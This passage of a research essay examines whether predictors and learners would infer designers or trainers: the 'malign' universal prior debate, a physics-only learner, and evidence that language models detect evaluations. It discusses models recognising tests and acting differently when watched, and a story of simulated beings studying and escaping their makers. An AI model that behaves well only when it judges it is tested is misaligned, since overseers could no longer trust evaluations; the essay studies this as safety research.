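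In another discussion, Christiano estimated that if one string of data in a quadrillion matters to anybody's decisions, a program that selects only from the strings that matter saves about 50 bits. A commenter replied that whatever makes a string matter should also provide a short description of it, without an agent having to choose it. Christiano disagreed, because a camera that a robot uses to make decisions is more important than other places on Earth but no simpler to describe.

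An invented example shows what the two disagree about. Suppose our universe contains 2^200 places from which a program could read data, and 2^60 of them are sensors attached to something that makes predictions. In this version the designers' universe has its own laws.

| What the program must specify | No designers | Designers |
|---|---|---|
| Our universe | 300 bits | 300 bits |
| The designers' universe | 0 bits | 100 bits |
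| Where to read data in it | 0 bits | 20 bits |
| That the designers run such simulations | 0 bits | 10 bits |
| Which place the data come from | 200 bits | 60 bits |
| Total | 500 bits | 490 bits |

The program with designers is 10 bits shorter, which gives it 1,024 times the weight. But the program without designers could also be shortened by first describing the kind of place to look for, "a sensor attached to something that makes predictions". If that description took 50 bits, the program would need 50 + 60 bits for its pointer instead of 200. Its total would be 410 bits, 80 fewer than the program with designers. The program with designers is shorter only if the description takes more than 130 bits, which is the number it uses to specify the designers' universe, the place to read and their decision to take part.

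Wyeth reduces the question to much the same comparison, between the laws of the designers' universe and a pointer to one predictor in ours. He doesn't know which is longer, but he gives a reason why the laws can't be much shorter than the pointer. If intelligent life fills the designers' universe, then given the short program for that universe, it takes few more bits to specify what intelligence is. A program without designers could use their universe as a source of examples, and then look for something similar in ours.

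### Attempts at numbers

Xu estimates the length of a program for the designers' universe using the Game of Life, a grid of square cells that are either live or dead. A live cell stays alive if two or three of its eight neighbours are live, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. In contests to write the shortest code, programmers have implemented these rules in 6 to 96 bytes, depending on the language. Xu takes the shortest version and adds 8 bytes for a starting pattern in an eight-by-eight square and 2 bytes to specify where to read the output, for a total of about 16 bytes, or 128 bits. He gives 10 to 1,000 bytes as a reasonable range.

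The rules are short, but the starting pattern is a guess. Xu's evidence is that a pattern of 10 cells can grow forever and that, in a variant of the game, a pattern of 12 cells can copy itself. Growth and copying are much simpler than intelligence. Choosing the language in which the game is shortest also brings back the problem of the Norse computer.

Xu compares this with the information needed to pick out one important decision made with the universal prior, which he estimates at a million bytes or more. The comparison shows that even 1,000 bytes for the designers would be a small part of the program, but not that including them makes the program shorter. For that, they must save more bits than they add, and a program without them might pick out the same decision in as few bits.

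In a 2022 post, Charlie Steiner counted the bits on both sides, expecting to find that designers had little weight. He starts with a person who lives for 80 years and receives 10 million bits a second through the senses, or about 10^16 bits in total. A program is better than a plain list of this experience only if it is shorter than 10^16 bits. Simulating the Earth alone would take too many bits, since the planet has about 10^51 electrons and describing their state would take something like 10^51 bits. Simulating the whole universe could take far fewer, because its laws and its beginning may be simple.

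Steiner allows a few hundred bits for describing the universe. Describing the observer takes less than a few thousand bits for a simple computer, or about 10^8 for a human, judging by the functional part of human DNA. The program then needs a code that picks out this observer from all others of the same kind, which Steiner thinks is probably much longer than the first two descriptions.

Steiner assumes that the designers' universe takes about as many bits as ours, so the comparison depends only on that last code. The program without designers must pick one observer out of everyone similar in our universe. The designers' program only has to pick one out of those who use the universal prior, in this universe and others. If somebody in our universe used the prior just once, the designers' code would be much shorter. If everyone used it, the two codes would be about equally long, and the designers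 would be at a disadvantage. He concludes, with about 85% confidence, that designers would dominate the prior for someone making the first important decision with it.

One reader thought the code for a location must be quite short. The observable universe contains about 10^185 Planck volumes, the smallest volumes physicists consider meaningful, and has lasted about 10^62 Planck times. Specifying one volume and one moment therefore takes about 615 + 206 = 821 bits. Steiner answered that this would be right in a classical universe, but that in a quantum one the program must also specify a branch, one of the many ways chance events might have gone. He suspects this takes an enormous number of bits.

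If he is right, it isn't clear that the designers avoid them. Different branches contain different data, so the designers' program also has to print the data from our branch rather than the others. A single use of the prior in our branch would correspond to a vast number of uses in other branches. The saving that Steiner attributes to a unique user may therefore be much smaller than the full length of a location's description.

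A critic who had answered Christiano's 2016 post point by point later estimated the probability of each step in the designers' story.

| Step | Best guess |
|---|---|
| Creatures with preferences evolve | 18 bits |
| The program has printed nothing before then | 18 bits |
| They correctly guess what it will read | 40 bits |
| They choose to supply data for other worlds' predictors, for purposes of their own | 20 bits |
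| Total | 96 bits |
| A program that selects important data without any creatures | 30 bits |

On these figures, the designer hypothesis does worse by 66 bits. The critic later lowered the 40-bit figure to 25, which reduces the gap to 51. The rival in the last row is the same as the neat witch's rival. If designers help only by concentrating on data that matter to somebody, a program can keep that selection rule and leave out the designers.

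Christiano replied that the rule would be hard to write. He thinks it is easier for a program to recognise something a civilisation has deliberately made conspicuous than to recognise an important decision. The critic first guessed that the difference was only 8 to 15 bits. Christiano also found the estimate that about one civilisation in a million (20 bits) would take an interest surprisingly low, though not indefensible.

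The critic's ranges for these guesses are wide enough that the designers' total could be as low as 47 bits, if every step were at the favourable end, while the rival's could be as high as 100. So the critic's figures don't rule out the designers having the lower total, and the totals would also change on another reference machine.

### Time, motive and what the designers can know

Because evolution takes time, life may appear late in a universe, and the program then has to start reading late too. Wyeth credits the researcher Abram Demski with noticing that specifying this starting time might take many bits. An arbitrary moment out of 10^62 takes about 206 bits to specify, but Xu points out that some very large numbers, such as 10^62 itself, have very short descriptions. The program without designers also needs a starting time, since the camera didn't exist at the beginning of the universe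 either.

A program might instead start reading when intelligent life appears. Wyeth thinks simple solutions like this defeat their own purpose. A program that can recognise intelligent life could use the same ability to find the predictor in our universe, and would not need designers.

The designers also don't know which program is running their universe. The critic who estimated each step of their story argued that nothing inside a simulated world can show its inhabitants which part of it the program prints, so they can only guess, however clever they are. Christiano accepts this but says that the obvious program has a similar problem, because only a minute fraction of all the rules for reading data from a universe would read one particular camera. The designers' guesses only have to be more likely to be right than a randomly chosen rule is to read that camera.

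It is also unclear why these civilisations would simulate other universes. Doing so takes computing power that they could use for things they value, and Xu mentions the possibility that civilisations with opposite aims would cancel out one another's influence. Wyeth suspects that caring about influence over other possible universes may be a philosophical mistake. If so, civilisations might become less likely to seek such influence as they grew wiser. The estimates of 10 or 20 bits for this step are guesses about the psychology of unknown creatures, much like guesses about what God would want to create.

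### Nostalgebraist's objection

In 2024 the LessWrong writer nostalgebraist objected to the whole argument on the grounds that the universal prior is uncomputable, which *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) also points out. The designers live inside a computer program, so they can't compute the prior or fully simulate anyone who does. Yet the argument assumes that they search through universes for people who use it.

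Nostalgebraist argues that the creatures in these programs would gain little by looking for people who use a practical approximation of the universal prior. Practical methods have to give answers in a reasonable time, so they favour programs that run quickly. A program that has to simulate an entire universe before it prints anything is extremely slow, so the methods the creatures can work out give them almost no weight. They can affect the universal prior itself, but Nostalgebraist concludes that they can't work out what it contains.

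Several readers thought the designers could do without exact calculation. We often predict what a competent person will do without simulating their brain, and a chess program can play well with only a crude model of how its opponent thinks. Nostalgebraist replied that small errors sometimes change the character of a problem. For example, a theory of airflow over a wing that ignores friction because it is slight leaves out the thin layer of slow air next to the surface, and so gets the forces on the wing badly wrong. Nobody has shown whether the errors stay small from one level to the next when a predictor contains a world that contains a rough copy of the predictor.

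Steiner's answer to part of this is that designers could simulate another universe up to the moment when somebody first consults the universal prior, and so reproduce the data up to then, because nothing before that moment depends on what the prior contains. This doesn't answer the point about practical methods, and Steiner regards the argument as mostly a curiosity because nobody has a device that computes the prior.

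Wyeth also guesses that the problem doesn't arise in practice. One reader of his post suggested considering only programs below a certain length that finish within a certain time, which keeps a similar guarantee on the total prediction error. Another pointed out that such a limit would usually exclude our own universe as a hypothesis too, since it takes so much computation to run. However, *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* extends the difficulty to neural networks large enough to simulate something like the Game of Life. But a network that could run such a world might never do so, and a civilisation would require vastly more computation than a few moving patterns.

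### A simpler simulation argument

In *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument*, Matolcsi (2024) argues that program lengths are a distraction. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had already argued that if advanced civilisations run many simulations of people like us, we are probably in one. Matolcsi imagines a very intelligent machine that predicts the results of important decisions. Simulating one such machine and what it observes takes little compute, so there might be millions of simulated machines for every real one. The machine could conclude that it is probably simulated without considering Turing machines.

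In this version, the designers outweigh reality because they run many simulations. In Christiano's, they might run only one, in a place that takes few bits to specify. Matolcsi thinks the two arguments are otherwise the same. In an infinite universe, there may be infinitely many observers of each kind, in which case we can't compare the kinds by counting. The universal prior is useful there because it weights observers by description length.

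He finds the results of that weighting strange. A friend who accepts it once joked that creating the hottest object in the known universe must have benefited our souls, because it made moments near that event easier to specify. (A reader objected that some natural particles have far more energy than any that people have produced.) The joke applies fairly to Christiano's argument, because whether designers outweigh reality depends on treating an event as more real, or at least more probable, when its location has a short description.

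The simpler argument avoids some of the difficulties nostalgebraist raises. Matolcsi says the designers could live in a universe like ours, and the machine only has to make reasonable guesses about them. But this argument no longer derives the designers from a short program, so we have to estimate directly how many civilisations run simulations and what they choose to simulate.

Readers disagreed about how much we could learn even if the argument worked. One reader accepted that we are probably in a simulation but thought nothing follows from this, since a simulation could contain anything. Sober makes a similar complaint about design arguments. Matolcsi believes a sufficiently intelligent reasoner could discover at least a little about what simulators tend to value. Wyeth, in a comment written before he changed his mind, doubted that the argument applied to anyone, because people so easily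 miscalculate description lengths by intuition. But he thought Matolcsi had generalised the argument correctly, and that Christiano's version was no more rigorous.

### Where the regress stops

Wyeth compares Christiano's argument with intelligent design. He imagines a dualist, who regards the mind as separate from the physical world and is surprised to be a thinking being instead of a rock. The dualist reasons that perhaps another thinking being created the universe and takes an interest in creatures like itself. Wyeth summarises this as "I think, therefore God exists", which he says Descartes in a sense tried to argue.

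The dualist shouldn't be surprised to be a thinking being rather than a rock, because only a thinking being can ask the question. Similarly, the universal prior gives the designers an advantage because it leaves out the fact that the data come from a predictor. If we supply that fact to both programs in the invented example, the one without designers needs only 60 bits to find the right sensor. Its total falls to 360 bits, against 490 for the program with designers, so the designers now add 130 bits and still don't improve the fit.

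Unlike the God of the design argument, these designers must have evolved, according to Wyeth. If the program had to include a description of intelligence, it could use that description to find the predictor directly, and the designers would be unnecessary. Dawkins was prepared to consider only this kind of superhuman designer, one that arises late in its own universe from something simpler.

Christiano's argument also gives an answer to Philo's question about what put the designer's ideas in order. Evolution did, under laws that fit into a short program, and the explanation stops at those laws. Someone could add another civilisation that simulates the first, but each new level makes the program longer unless it saves bits somewhere else. If every level adds 10 bits, all the hypotheses with two or more levels together have 1/1,023 of the weight of the hypothesis with one, so the total weight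 stays finite even if the series of designers is endless. Philo could still ask why the explanation shouldn't stop at the laws of our own universe. The only reason in Christiano's argument is that including a simulating civilisation might make the program shorter.

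## A learner that has never met people

Suppose engineers train a system only on physics and mathematics problems. Its data contain no stories, news, computer code or anything else about people or machines. The system reads a problem, gives an answer, and gets a reward if the answer matches a key. The trainer hypothesis, that an agent chose these tasks and rewards for a purpose, is true of this learner. But the learner could follow Philo's advice and stop at the patterns in its data. Whether it would do better to posit a trainer depends on how many bits the hypothesis takes to state and how many it saves in describing the data.

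### Why anyone would build one

In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), the AI researchers Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant give several reasons for safety researchers to put more effort into "approaches that work well in the absence of human models" (quoted in MIRI's *February 2019 Newsletter*). By a human model they mean whatever a system has learned about what people want, approve of or do. They ask for this work to be done alongside the usual work on systems that learn what people want.

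Their first reason concerns checking a system's work. Suppose a very capable system designs a transit network for a new city, and people inspect the plan before building it. If the system has learned about transport but nothing about its inspectors, a plan that looks good probably is good. A system that has also learned what impresses inspectors may have found a plan that only looks good. Kumar and Garrabrant compare the second system to a student who studies past exam papers instead of the subject, so a high mark is no longer strong evidence of what the student knows.

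Second, bugs do more harm in a system that knows what people care about. A programming error that reverses a puzzle solver's goal makes it fail at puzzles, but the same error in a system whose goal is based on human preferences may make it seek out whatever people like least. OpenAI had a small accident of this kind in 2019, when a bug flipped the sign of the reward while the company was training its language model GPT-2 on human ratings. OpenAI had told raters to give sexually explicit text very low marks, so the model learned to write only sexually explicit text.

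Kumar and Garrabrant add that a good model of human psychology makes it easier to manipulate people, and that a detailed enough model of a person might itself be able to suffer. They also acknowledge that it's hard to put a system to good use if it knows nothing about what its users want. One answer is to give it narrow work. Cold Takes' *High-level hopes for AI alignment* suggests a "limited AI" that carries out particular helpful tasks, such as research on how to make less limited systems safe.

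The most relevant drawback is that people still have to set the tasks. Kumar and Garrabrant think that even abstract puzzles contain a little information about their designers.

### Four clues and the patterns that replace them

A physics and mathematics course would offer at least four clues that a trainer exists. For each one, a bare regularity predicts the data about as well as the hypothesis of a trainer does.

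| Clue | What a trainer would explain | Bare regularity |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks grow harder | A teacher starts with easy problems | Difficulty rises with a problem's place in the series |
| The notation is in base ten, and 9.81 keeps turning up as an acceleration | The writers have ten fingers and live on a planet with that gravity | These symbols and values are common |
| Rewards track one goal | Somebody wants correct answers | An answer earns a reward if it satisfies the equations |
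| Some topics never appear, and some keys are wrong | Somebody avoided those topics and made slips | These topics have frequency zero, and one key in 2,000 has two digits swapped |

The notation is the weakest clue, because trainers in general have no reason to prefer base ten to base eight. Specifying a trainer who uses base ten adds about as many bits to the hypothesis as it saves in describing the notation, as with the lottery rigged for one particular winner.

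The errors are more promising, because human errors follow patterns. People copy a number from the previous problem, hit a neighbouring key, or get careless at the end of a long batch. One tired person could explain all these patterns, but a learner can also record each one separately, without any concept of a keyboard.

A trainer would at least unify the four clues. But if each regularity takes 40 bits to state, a trainer hypothesis that replaced all four would save only 160 bits. To justify thousands of bits, the hypothesis has to predict something that the regularities don't. For example, suppose the learner finds a way to earn rewards without solving the problem, and the engineers then change the scoring. A learner with a good model of its trainer would expect the change, while one that knew only the old regularities would not. After a few such changes, it would also be a regularity that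 these tricks eventually stop working. The trainer hypothesis therefore tends to have a small advantage in predicting new kinds of events, which shrinks as they become familiar.

### How many tasks it takes to pay for a trainer

Some invented numbers show how much a small lead is worth. Chance, which treats the order of the tasks as random, costs nothing extra. The regularity "tasks get harder" costs 40 bits and saves 0.09 bits a task, which means that on average it gives each task about 1.06 times the probability that chance does. The trainer hypothesis saves 0.10 bits a task but costs 50,000 bits, because the learner has to build the idea of an agent with goals from nothing. (That is far less than the million bits we supposed for Thor's mind, since a rough model of how a teacher chooses problems needn't include a temper.)

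After n tasks, the two hypotheses lead chance by

regularity: 0.09n − 40 bits

trainer: 0.10n − 50,000 bits.

The last column of the next table is for a second learner, which already models people. Given what this learner already has, the trainer's conditional description length is only 30 bits.

| Tasks | Regularity | Trainer, from nothing | Trainer, if the system already models people |
|---|---|---|---|
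| 100 | −31 | −49,990 | −20 |
| 1,000 | 50 | −49,900 | 70 |
| 500,000 | 44,960 | 0 | 49,970 |
| 4,996,000 | 449,600 | 449,600 | 499,570 |
| 10,000,000 | 899,960 | 950,000 | 999,970 |

For the first learner, the regularity overtakes chance after 445 tasks. The trainer draws level with chance after 500,000 tasks and leads it by 10 bits, or about 1,000 to 1, after another 100. The regularity is still almost 45,000 bits ahead of the trainer at that point, so the case for a trainer looks strong only if it is compared with chance alone. The trainer gains only 0.01 bits a task on the regularity, so closing the initial gap takes 49,960 / 0.01 = 4,996,000 tasks, or about 5 million.

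For the second learner, the trainer hypothesis starts 10 bits ahead of the regularity hypothesis and gains another bit on it every 100 tasks. It beats chance after 300 tasks. This result doesn't depend much on the trainer hypothesis being simpler than the regularity hypothesis. If it took 60 bits to describe instead of 30, it would still overtake the regularity hypothesis after 2,000 tasks.

Five million tasks is not a lot of training data. In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) trained small networks on 64 million sequences each, in 500,000 batches of 128. So a learner that started with no concept of an agent could in principle see enough data for the hypothesis of a trainer to justify its added complexity.

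That point depends heavily on the lead of 0.01 bits. With a lead of 0.001 bits, it would come after about 50 million tasks. A better regularity could remove the lead altogether. Suppose "tasks get harder after a run of correct answers" takes 100 bits to state and saves 0.10 bits a task, as much as the trainer hypothesis does. The trainer hypothesis would then always need 49,900 more bits, even though it is true. It can become the shorter description in the long run only if its predictions include something that would take more than 50,000 bits to state without it, or that nobody could state without describing an agent.

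### Do neural networks favour short descriptions?

The calculation assumes a learner that follows Bayes' theorem and halves a hypothesis's prior probability for each extra bit. Nobody programs that rule into neural networks, but several experiments suggest that they behave a little as if they followed it.

The clearest evidence comes from the randomly set networks in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*. Mingard and colleagues studied functions that take seven yes-or-no inputs and return one yes or no. There are 128 possible inputs, so there are 2^128 such functions. They set the weights of a ten-layer network at random 100 million times and recorded which function it computed each time. They measured each function's complexity with a Lempel-Ziv method, which compresses a string by finding repeated stretches. With each extra bit of complexity, the probability of a given function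 roughly halved while the number of functions roughly doubled, so the network was about as likely to compute a simple function as a complex one. A function picked at random from all 2^128 would almost certainly be complex.

They then weakened the preference by drawing the weights from a wider range. They trained both kinds of network on 64 of the inputs and tested them on the other 64. There are 2^64 functions that fit the training half perfectly, and a learner that picks among them at random does no better than chance on the test half. The network with the strong preference did well when the target function was simple. The other network did much worse. It still gave the simplest functions about 10^25 times the average probability, but that wasn't enough to offset the enormous number of complex functions. Neither network did well on very complex targets.

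Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, found a similar preference in language models. They generated number sequences from short formulas, such as (2 + i) × i, which gives 0, 3, 8, 15. The probability GPT-3 gave a sequence fell exponentially as the sequence's shortest formula grew longer, and the largest version, with 175 billion parameters, favoured simple sequences more than much smaller versions did. GPT-2 networks with random weights, which had never seen any data, also produced simple repeating sequences far more often than complicated ones, so GPT-3 need not have learned its preference entirely from text. Training made the preference stronger, but a physics learner would probably start with some preference for simplicity.

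Training can also change this preference. *Binarized neural networks converge toward algorithmic simplicity* (Sakabe, Abrahão and colleagues, 2026) reports that networks whose weights can take only two values move towards simplicity during training.

Grau-Moya and colleagues tried to teach networks something like the universal prior. They generated random programs in a language with seven instructions, ran each program for up to 1,000 steps, and trained networks to predict the output, which was at most 256 symbols long. Bigger networks predicted better, but all of them did worse on the output of longer programs, as a learner with a length-based prior would. But the generator produced short programs more often than long ones, so the experiment shows that networks can learn such a prior from suitable data, which a physics course might not provide.

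The networks also had trouble outside the range of their training. On sequences of 1,024 symbols, Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, often did worse than every other type. Young and Witbrock suggest in *Transformers As Approximations of Solomonoff Induction* (2024) that this may be a side effect of how these networks numbered the positions in a sequence, since their training included no position above 256.

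The most sceptical result comes from *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026), which tested 26 versions of language models, with between 0.8 and 35 billion parameters, on digit streams from a set of 177,591 programs. It compared the models with a simple method that predicts each digit from how often it has appeared so far. A mixture of hypotheses that gave this method a tenth of its weight could never fall more than log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits behind it. After 24 symbols, the best model was 4.5 bits behind the simple method, the median model 36.5 and the worst 128.

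This is good evidence that ordinary language models are not mixtures of programs weighted by length. It doesn't contradict Goldblum and colleagues, because a model can prefer simple sequences without weighting them in exactly that way. The models also gave some probability to continuations that none of the programs would produce. A network trained on such streams would presumably learn not to do this.

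### Simple functions and short worlds

These experiments show that networks favour simple functions, such as rules whose outputs repeat a lot. They don't measure how complex a trainer hypothesis would be for a network. That hypothesis is more like a short program for a world in which somebody with a goal chooses the next problem.

A short program can print the first million binary digits of pi, so their description length is small. But a method that looks for repeated stretches, such as Lempel-Ziv compression, finds nothing useful in them and treats them as random. If a network's preference resembles Lempel-Ziv compression, as it did in the seven-input experiment, a hypothesis whose predictions follow from a long computation gains little from being short. We would still have to ask, as Sterkenburg recommends, which patterns a given network favours, and then whether those patterns make hypotheses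 about agents simple or complex for that network.

Computing time matters as well. The physics learner already has some of the laws of nature, and those laws produce people, among other things. Its description of the trainer hypothesis could in principle be very short, such as "run the laws until somebody writes a physics exam, and read the next question". As with the civilisations in the universal prior, the description would not have to mention minds. But it would be useless for prediction, because the computation would have to reproduce billions of years of history. Goldblum and colleagues point out that Transformers do a limited amount of computation for each input, which prevents them from using many short algorithms that would otherwise predict well. Such a network would need a ready-made model of a trainer, which would take far more bits to describe but far fewer steps to run.

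A theorem in Li and Teng's *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (October 2026) gives another reason not to expect a network to switch to the trainer hypothesis on schedule. It concerns a predictor whose expected total loss exceeds that of the ideal Bayesian predictor by a small amount, η bits. Averaged over environments by prior weight, the predictor's total squared error exceeds the ideal by at most about 0.69η. But in a single environment with weight w, the excess can be on the order of η/w. An environment that takes 20 bits to describe has a weight of about one in a million, so a shortfall of one bit could produce an excess error of about a million there.

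The proof uses a predictor that copies the ideal one except after some very unlikely history, when it starts guessing. This barely raises its average error, because the history almost never occurs. But in the one environment where the history always occurs, the predictor keeps guessing for a very long time. A world that takes 50,000 bits to describe because it contains a trainer is an extreme case of such an environment. A network could be nearly perfect on average and still fail to make the trainer's predictions after 5 million tasks, or any number engineers could supply.

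### When the trainer would improve an answer

The worked example also assumed that the learner benefits from predicting which task comes next. That is true if its training rewards it for predicting every symbol of the course, including the problems. The system described at the start of this section only has to answer problems. If a ball falls from rest for three seconds near the earth's surface, it falls about 44 metres, whoever wrote the question. Knowing that the next problem will be harder doesn't help with this one. So the savings of 0.09 and 0.10 bits a task both drop to zero, and training does not favour either hypothesis.

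A model of the trainer helps with the answer only in special cases, such as when a question is ambiguous or the key is wrong in a way that someone who knew the writer could guess. Suppose one task in 1,000 is like this, and the trainer hypothesis does better than the regularities by 0.01 bits on each of those tasks. Its average lead is then 0.00001 bits a task, and it needs about 5 billion tasks to overtake them. Engineers can change this by changing the data. Li and Teng show that if a fixed share of training goes to a rare family of tasks, the guarantee for that family depends on the share instead of the family's original rarity. If 1% of the course consisted of questions about what the examiner had in mind, modeling the examiner would help a network often enough to be worth learning.

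However, training doesn't penalize a network for each idea it represents. A large network may have plenty of unused capacity, and an idea it learned for one purpose remains available for others. Mathematics includes game theory, which is about players who choose moves to get what they want. A learner that had solved thousands of such problems would have a fair model of a goal-seeking agent without having read anything about people. If this reduced the information needed to specify a trainer from 50,000 bits to 2,000, the trainer hypothesis would overtake the regularity in the worked example after 196,000 tasks instead of 5 million.

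### Inferring makers from very little data

Yudkowsky has long argued that a strong reasoner would need much less evidence than people expect. His 2008 short story *That Alien Message* takes place in a world where the average IQ is 140 by our standards. One night, stars begin to brighten or dim, one about every second as seen from Earth, each by a factor of exactly 256, and people quickly suspect a binary message. Yudkowsky argues that a large team of experts who studied such a message bit by bit could work out something like Galileo's law of falling bodies from one or two frames of a picture.

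Rational Animations' *That Alien Message* (2024) is an animated version of the story. According to a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, people in the video realise they live in a simulation run by less intelligent, five-dimensional aliens, study the aliens for millions of subjective years, and eventually escape. If a mind can learn that much from a little starlight, a few thousand physics problems might be enough for a learner to infer that it has a trainer.

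The timing in the story is good evidence against chance. Suppose each star changes within a millisecond of its scheduled moment, where chance would spread the changes evenly over a second. Each change is then about 10 bits of evidence against chance, so 5,000 changes, which take less than an hour and a half, provide about 50,000 bits. If chance were the only alternative, that would be enough to favor an agent, even for someone who had no concept of one and had to specify it from nothing. But the rule "a star changes every 1.005 seconds" takes a few dozen bits to state and predicts the timing just as well, so the timing alone can't identify a sender. The content might, if it decodes into pictures of the senders' home.

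Like Plantinga's explorers, the people in the story have known other people all their lives. For them, the hypothesis "somebody is signalling to us" takes about 30 bits to specify, as it does for the second learner. Their success doesn't show that a mind with no concept of an agent could make the same inference as quickly.

Yudkowsky's argument is stronger as a claim about thinking time. The physics learner can't simulate the history of the earth, but a powerful enough reasoner might not have to. It could work out in general terms that chemistry allows molecules that copy themselves, that copying with errors leads to selection, and that selection may produce things that pursue goals. It would then have the idea of an agent without any data about one, and would no longer need most of the 50,000 bits to specify the trainer. If 500 bits remained, the trainer would overtake the regularity after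 46,000 tasks. The limit on computation per input also matters less for a system that can reason through many steps before it answers.

Nobody has measured how far a trained network could get along this route, and it would need some reason to start. Training on correct answers gives it very little reason. But a system that had learned to look for explanations in general, because doing so helped it with physics, might also look for an explanation of why its problems keep getting harder.

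Leaving people out of the data makes it harder for a system to infer that it has a trainer, but how much harder depends on how well the system reasons. Engineers can also reduce how much the system would gain from this inference. Kumar and Garrabrant think that a system trained in a virtual environment generated by a program is much less likely to develop models of people than one trained on human text and video. The same approach would work for a physics course. If one program generated the problems at random and another shuffled them, the data would contain no teacher's ordering and few human mistakes. Somebody would still have chosen the program, but the system could predict the problems as well from a description of the program as from any description of the person who wrote it.

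## A language model that has read about its makers

A company usually trains a language model in two stages. In the first, called pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word in a very large collection of text. The company then trains it further on conversations and tasks, often by reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores the model's answers and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The pre-training text includes news about AI companies, papers on how they train models, and published test questions.

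A language model can justify the idea of an agent by the bits it saves on text, whereas the physics learner could justify it only by small savings on its tasks. Suppose a good description of AI companies and their methods takes a million bits and saves a tenth of a bit on each word anyone has written about AI. The description makes up for its own length after ten million words, and people have written far more than that on the subject. The trainer hypothesis then needs only the extra bits to specify that this description applies in the present case. If the model can represent about 1,000 kinds of source for a passage, such as a court transcript, a recipe or an AI training run, singling out one of them takes about 10 bits. Plantinga's explorers made the same saving on the tractors, because they already knew about builders. Companies often make even those 10 bits unnecessary by telling the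 model in its instructions that it is an AI.

### Concept, inference and action

A model has the concept of a trainer if it represents what training and testing are. It may have this concept without drawing any conclusion about its current input. It may also infer that an input comes from a test and still answer the same way it would answer a customer.

Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for any of these, so their figures are hard to compare. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) covers 37 open models, which anyone can download, and reports that detecting a test and behaving differently in one can diverge substantially. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026), a review of methods for studying language models, likewise concludes that evaluation awareness is "not a single transparent variable".

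### Guessing that an input is a test

Recent models comment on tests more often than their predecessors did. In November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with a system card, the safety report that companies publish alongside a model. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the card's main findings, including that the new model showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra had in September. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had run GPT-6 Astra in six simulated situations and read the reasoning it wrote before answering. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), that reasoning expressed awareness of a test in 41.1% of samples, against 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5 at the same level of effort. At the highest level of effort the rate was 50.6%. Apollo thought the model's good behaviour was not much evidence about its alignment, given these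 rates and only three days of testing.

Anthropic also looks for evaluation awareness inside the network. For Claude Mythos 5.2, also released in November 2026, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript of an automated audit, and a judge scored the transcript from 1 to 10 for evaluation awareness. According to figures quoted in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), 43% of transcripts scored 6 or higher, compared with 36%, 35% and 32% for three earlier models. But a score of 6 requires evidence that the awareness shaped a choice, so the figure measures inference and action together and leaves out any transcript in which the model recognised the test and carried on as usual.

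How often a model says it is being tested is little evidence that it can recognize tests unless we also know how often it says so in ordinary use. If a model calls 40% of tests "a test" and says the same of 40% of real conversations, the remark has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is no evidence that the model can tell them apart. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) makes this comparison and finds that, except on one set of adversarial prompts, the model Beam mentioned being tested about as often in safety evaluations as in real traffic. The report adds that a model may be aware of a test without mentioning it.

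*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models up to five closed questions about where each of 746 transcripts came from. Of these transcripts, 413 came from tests and 333 from real use. A model's score is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing would give 0.5 and perfect discrimination 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Within each of the three companies' model families, the newest model did best.

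This is good evidence that models can make the inference when someone suggests it to them, but weaker evidence that they would think of it unprompted. Li and colleagues say they measured only the ability. Some of that ability may come from judging style. When six models judged one another's real conversations, all of them rated those written by one Claude model the most natural, and differences between the models that wrote the transcripts accounted for 11.25% of the variation in the ratings. A model that has learned "tests are written like this" is using only a pattern, and needn't represent anyone who wrote the test.

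For a model that has the concept, the remaining penalty on the hypothesis "this is a test" depends mostly on how common tests are. If one conversation in 1,024 is a test, the hypothesis starts 10 bits behind. If the model detects something suspicious in 80% of tests and 20% of real conversations, its suspicion provides two bits of evidence for a test, so the odds are still about 256 to 1 that the conversation is real. A question that appears a million times more often in tests than in real conversations would provide about 20 bits, making the odds about 1,000 to 1 in favour of a test. During reinforcement learning, a trainer always chooses the input, but the model has to infer from the input alone whether it is in training.

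### What the network represents before anyone grades it

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for the concept of being evaluated inside six open models. They used 16 pairs of short prompts from earlier work by Hua and colleagues. One prompt in each pair announced a real user and the other an AI evaluator. They averaged the difference in each model's internal activity between the paired prompts, then measured how far new prompts shifted the activity in that direction. The new prompts came from real conversations and from an honesty test called MASK. At each model's best layer, this measure separated the real conversations from the MASK prompts with a score above 0.7 on the scale that Li and colleagues used, and random directions did worse.

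A judge found no sign of evaluation awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's replies, and the internal measure poorly predicted which replies would show it. We can therefore infer little about whether a model has the concept from its failure to mention it.

Two of the models, from the Olmo family, come with copies saved at successive stages of training. The internal distinction was already present after pre-training, before the models were trained to hold conversations, and training on example conversations made it clearer. This suggests that a model can learn the concept from reading. But MASK's questions are more polished than real users' messages, so the measure may partly detect polish. Polish is less likely to be the whole explanation because the measure was derived from phrases about evaluators.

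A model also has to connect what it has read to itself, and older experiments show that it can. In *Taken out of context* (2023), Berglund and colleagues trained models on descriptions of invented chatbots, one of which always answered in German. When they later gave a model that chatbot's role, it could answer in German without having seen any examples of the chatbot doing so, but only if it had read many paraphrases of the description.

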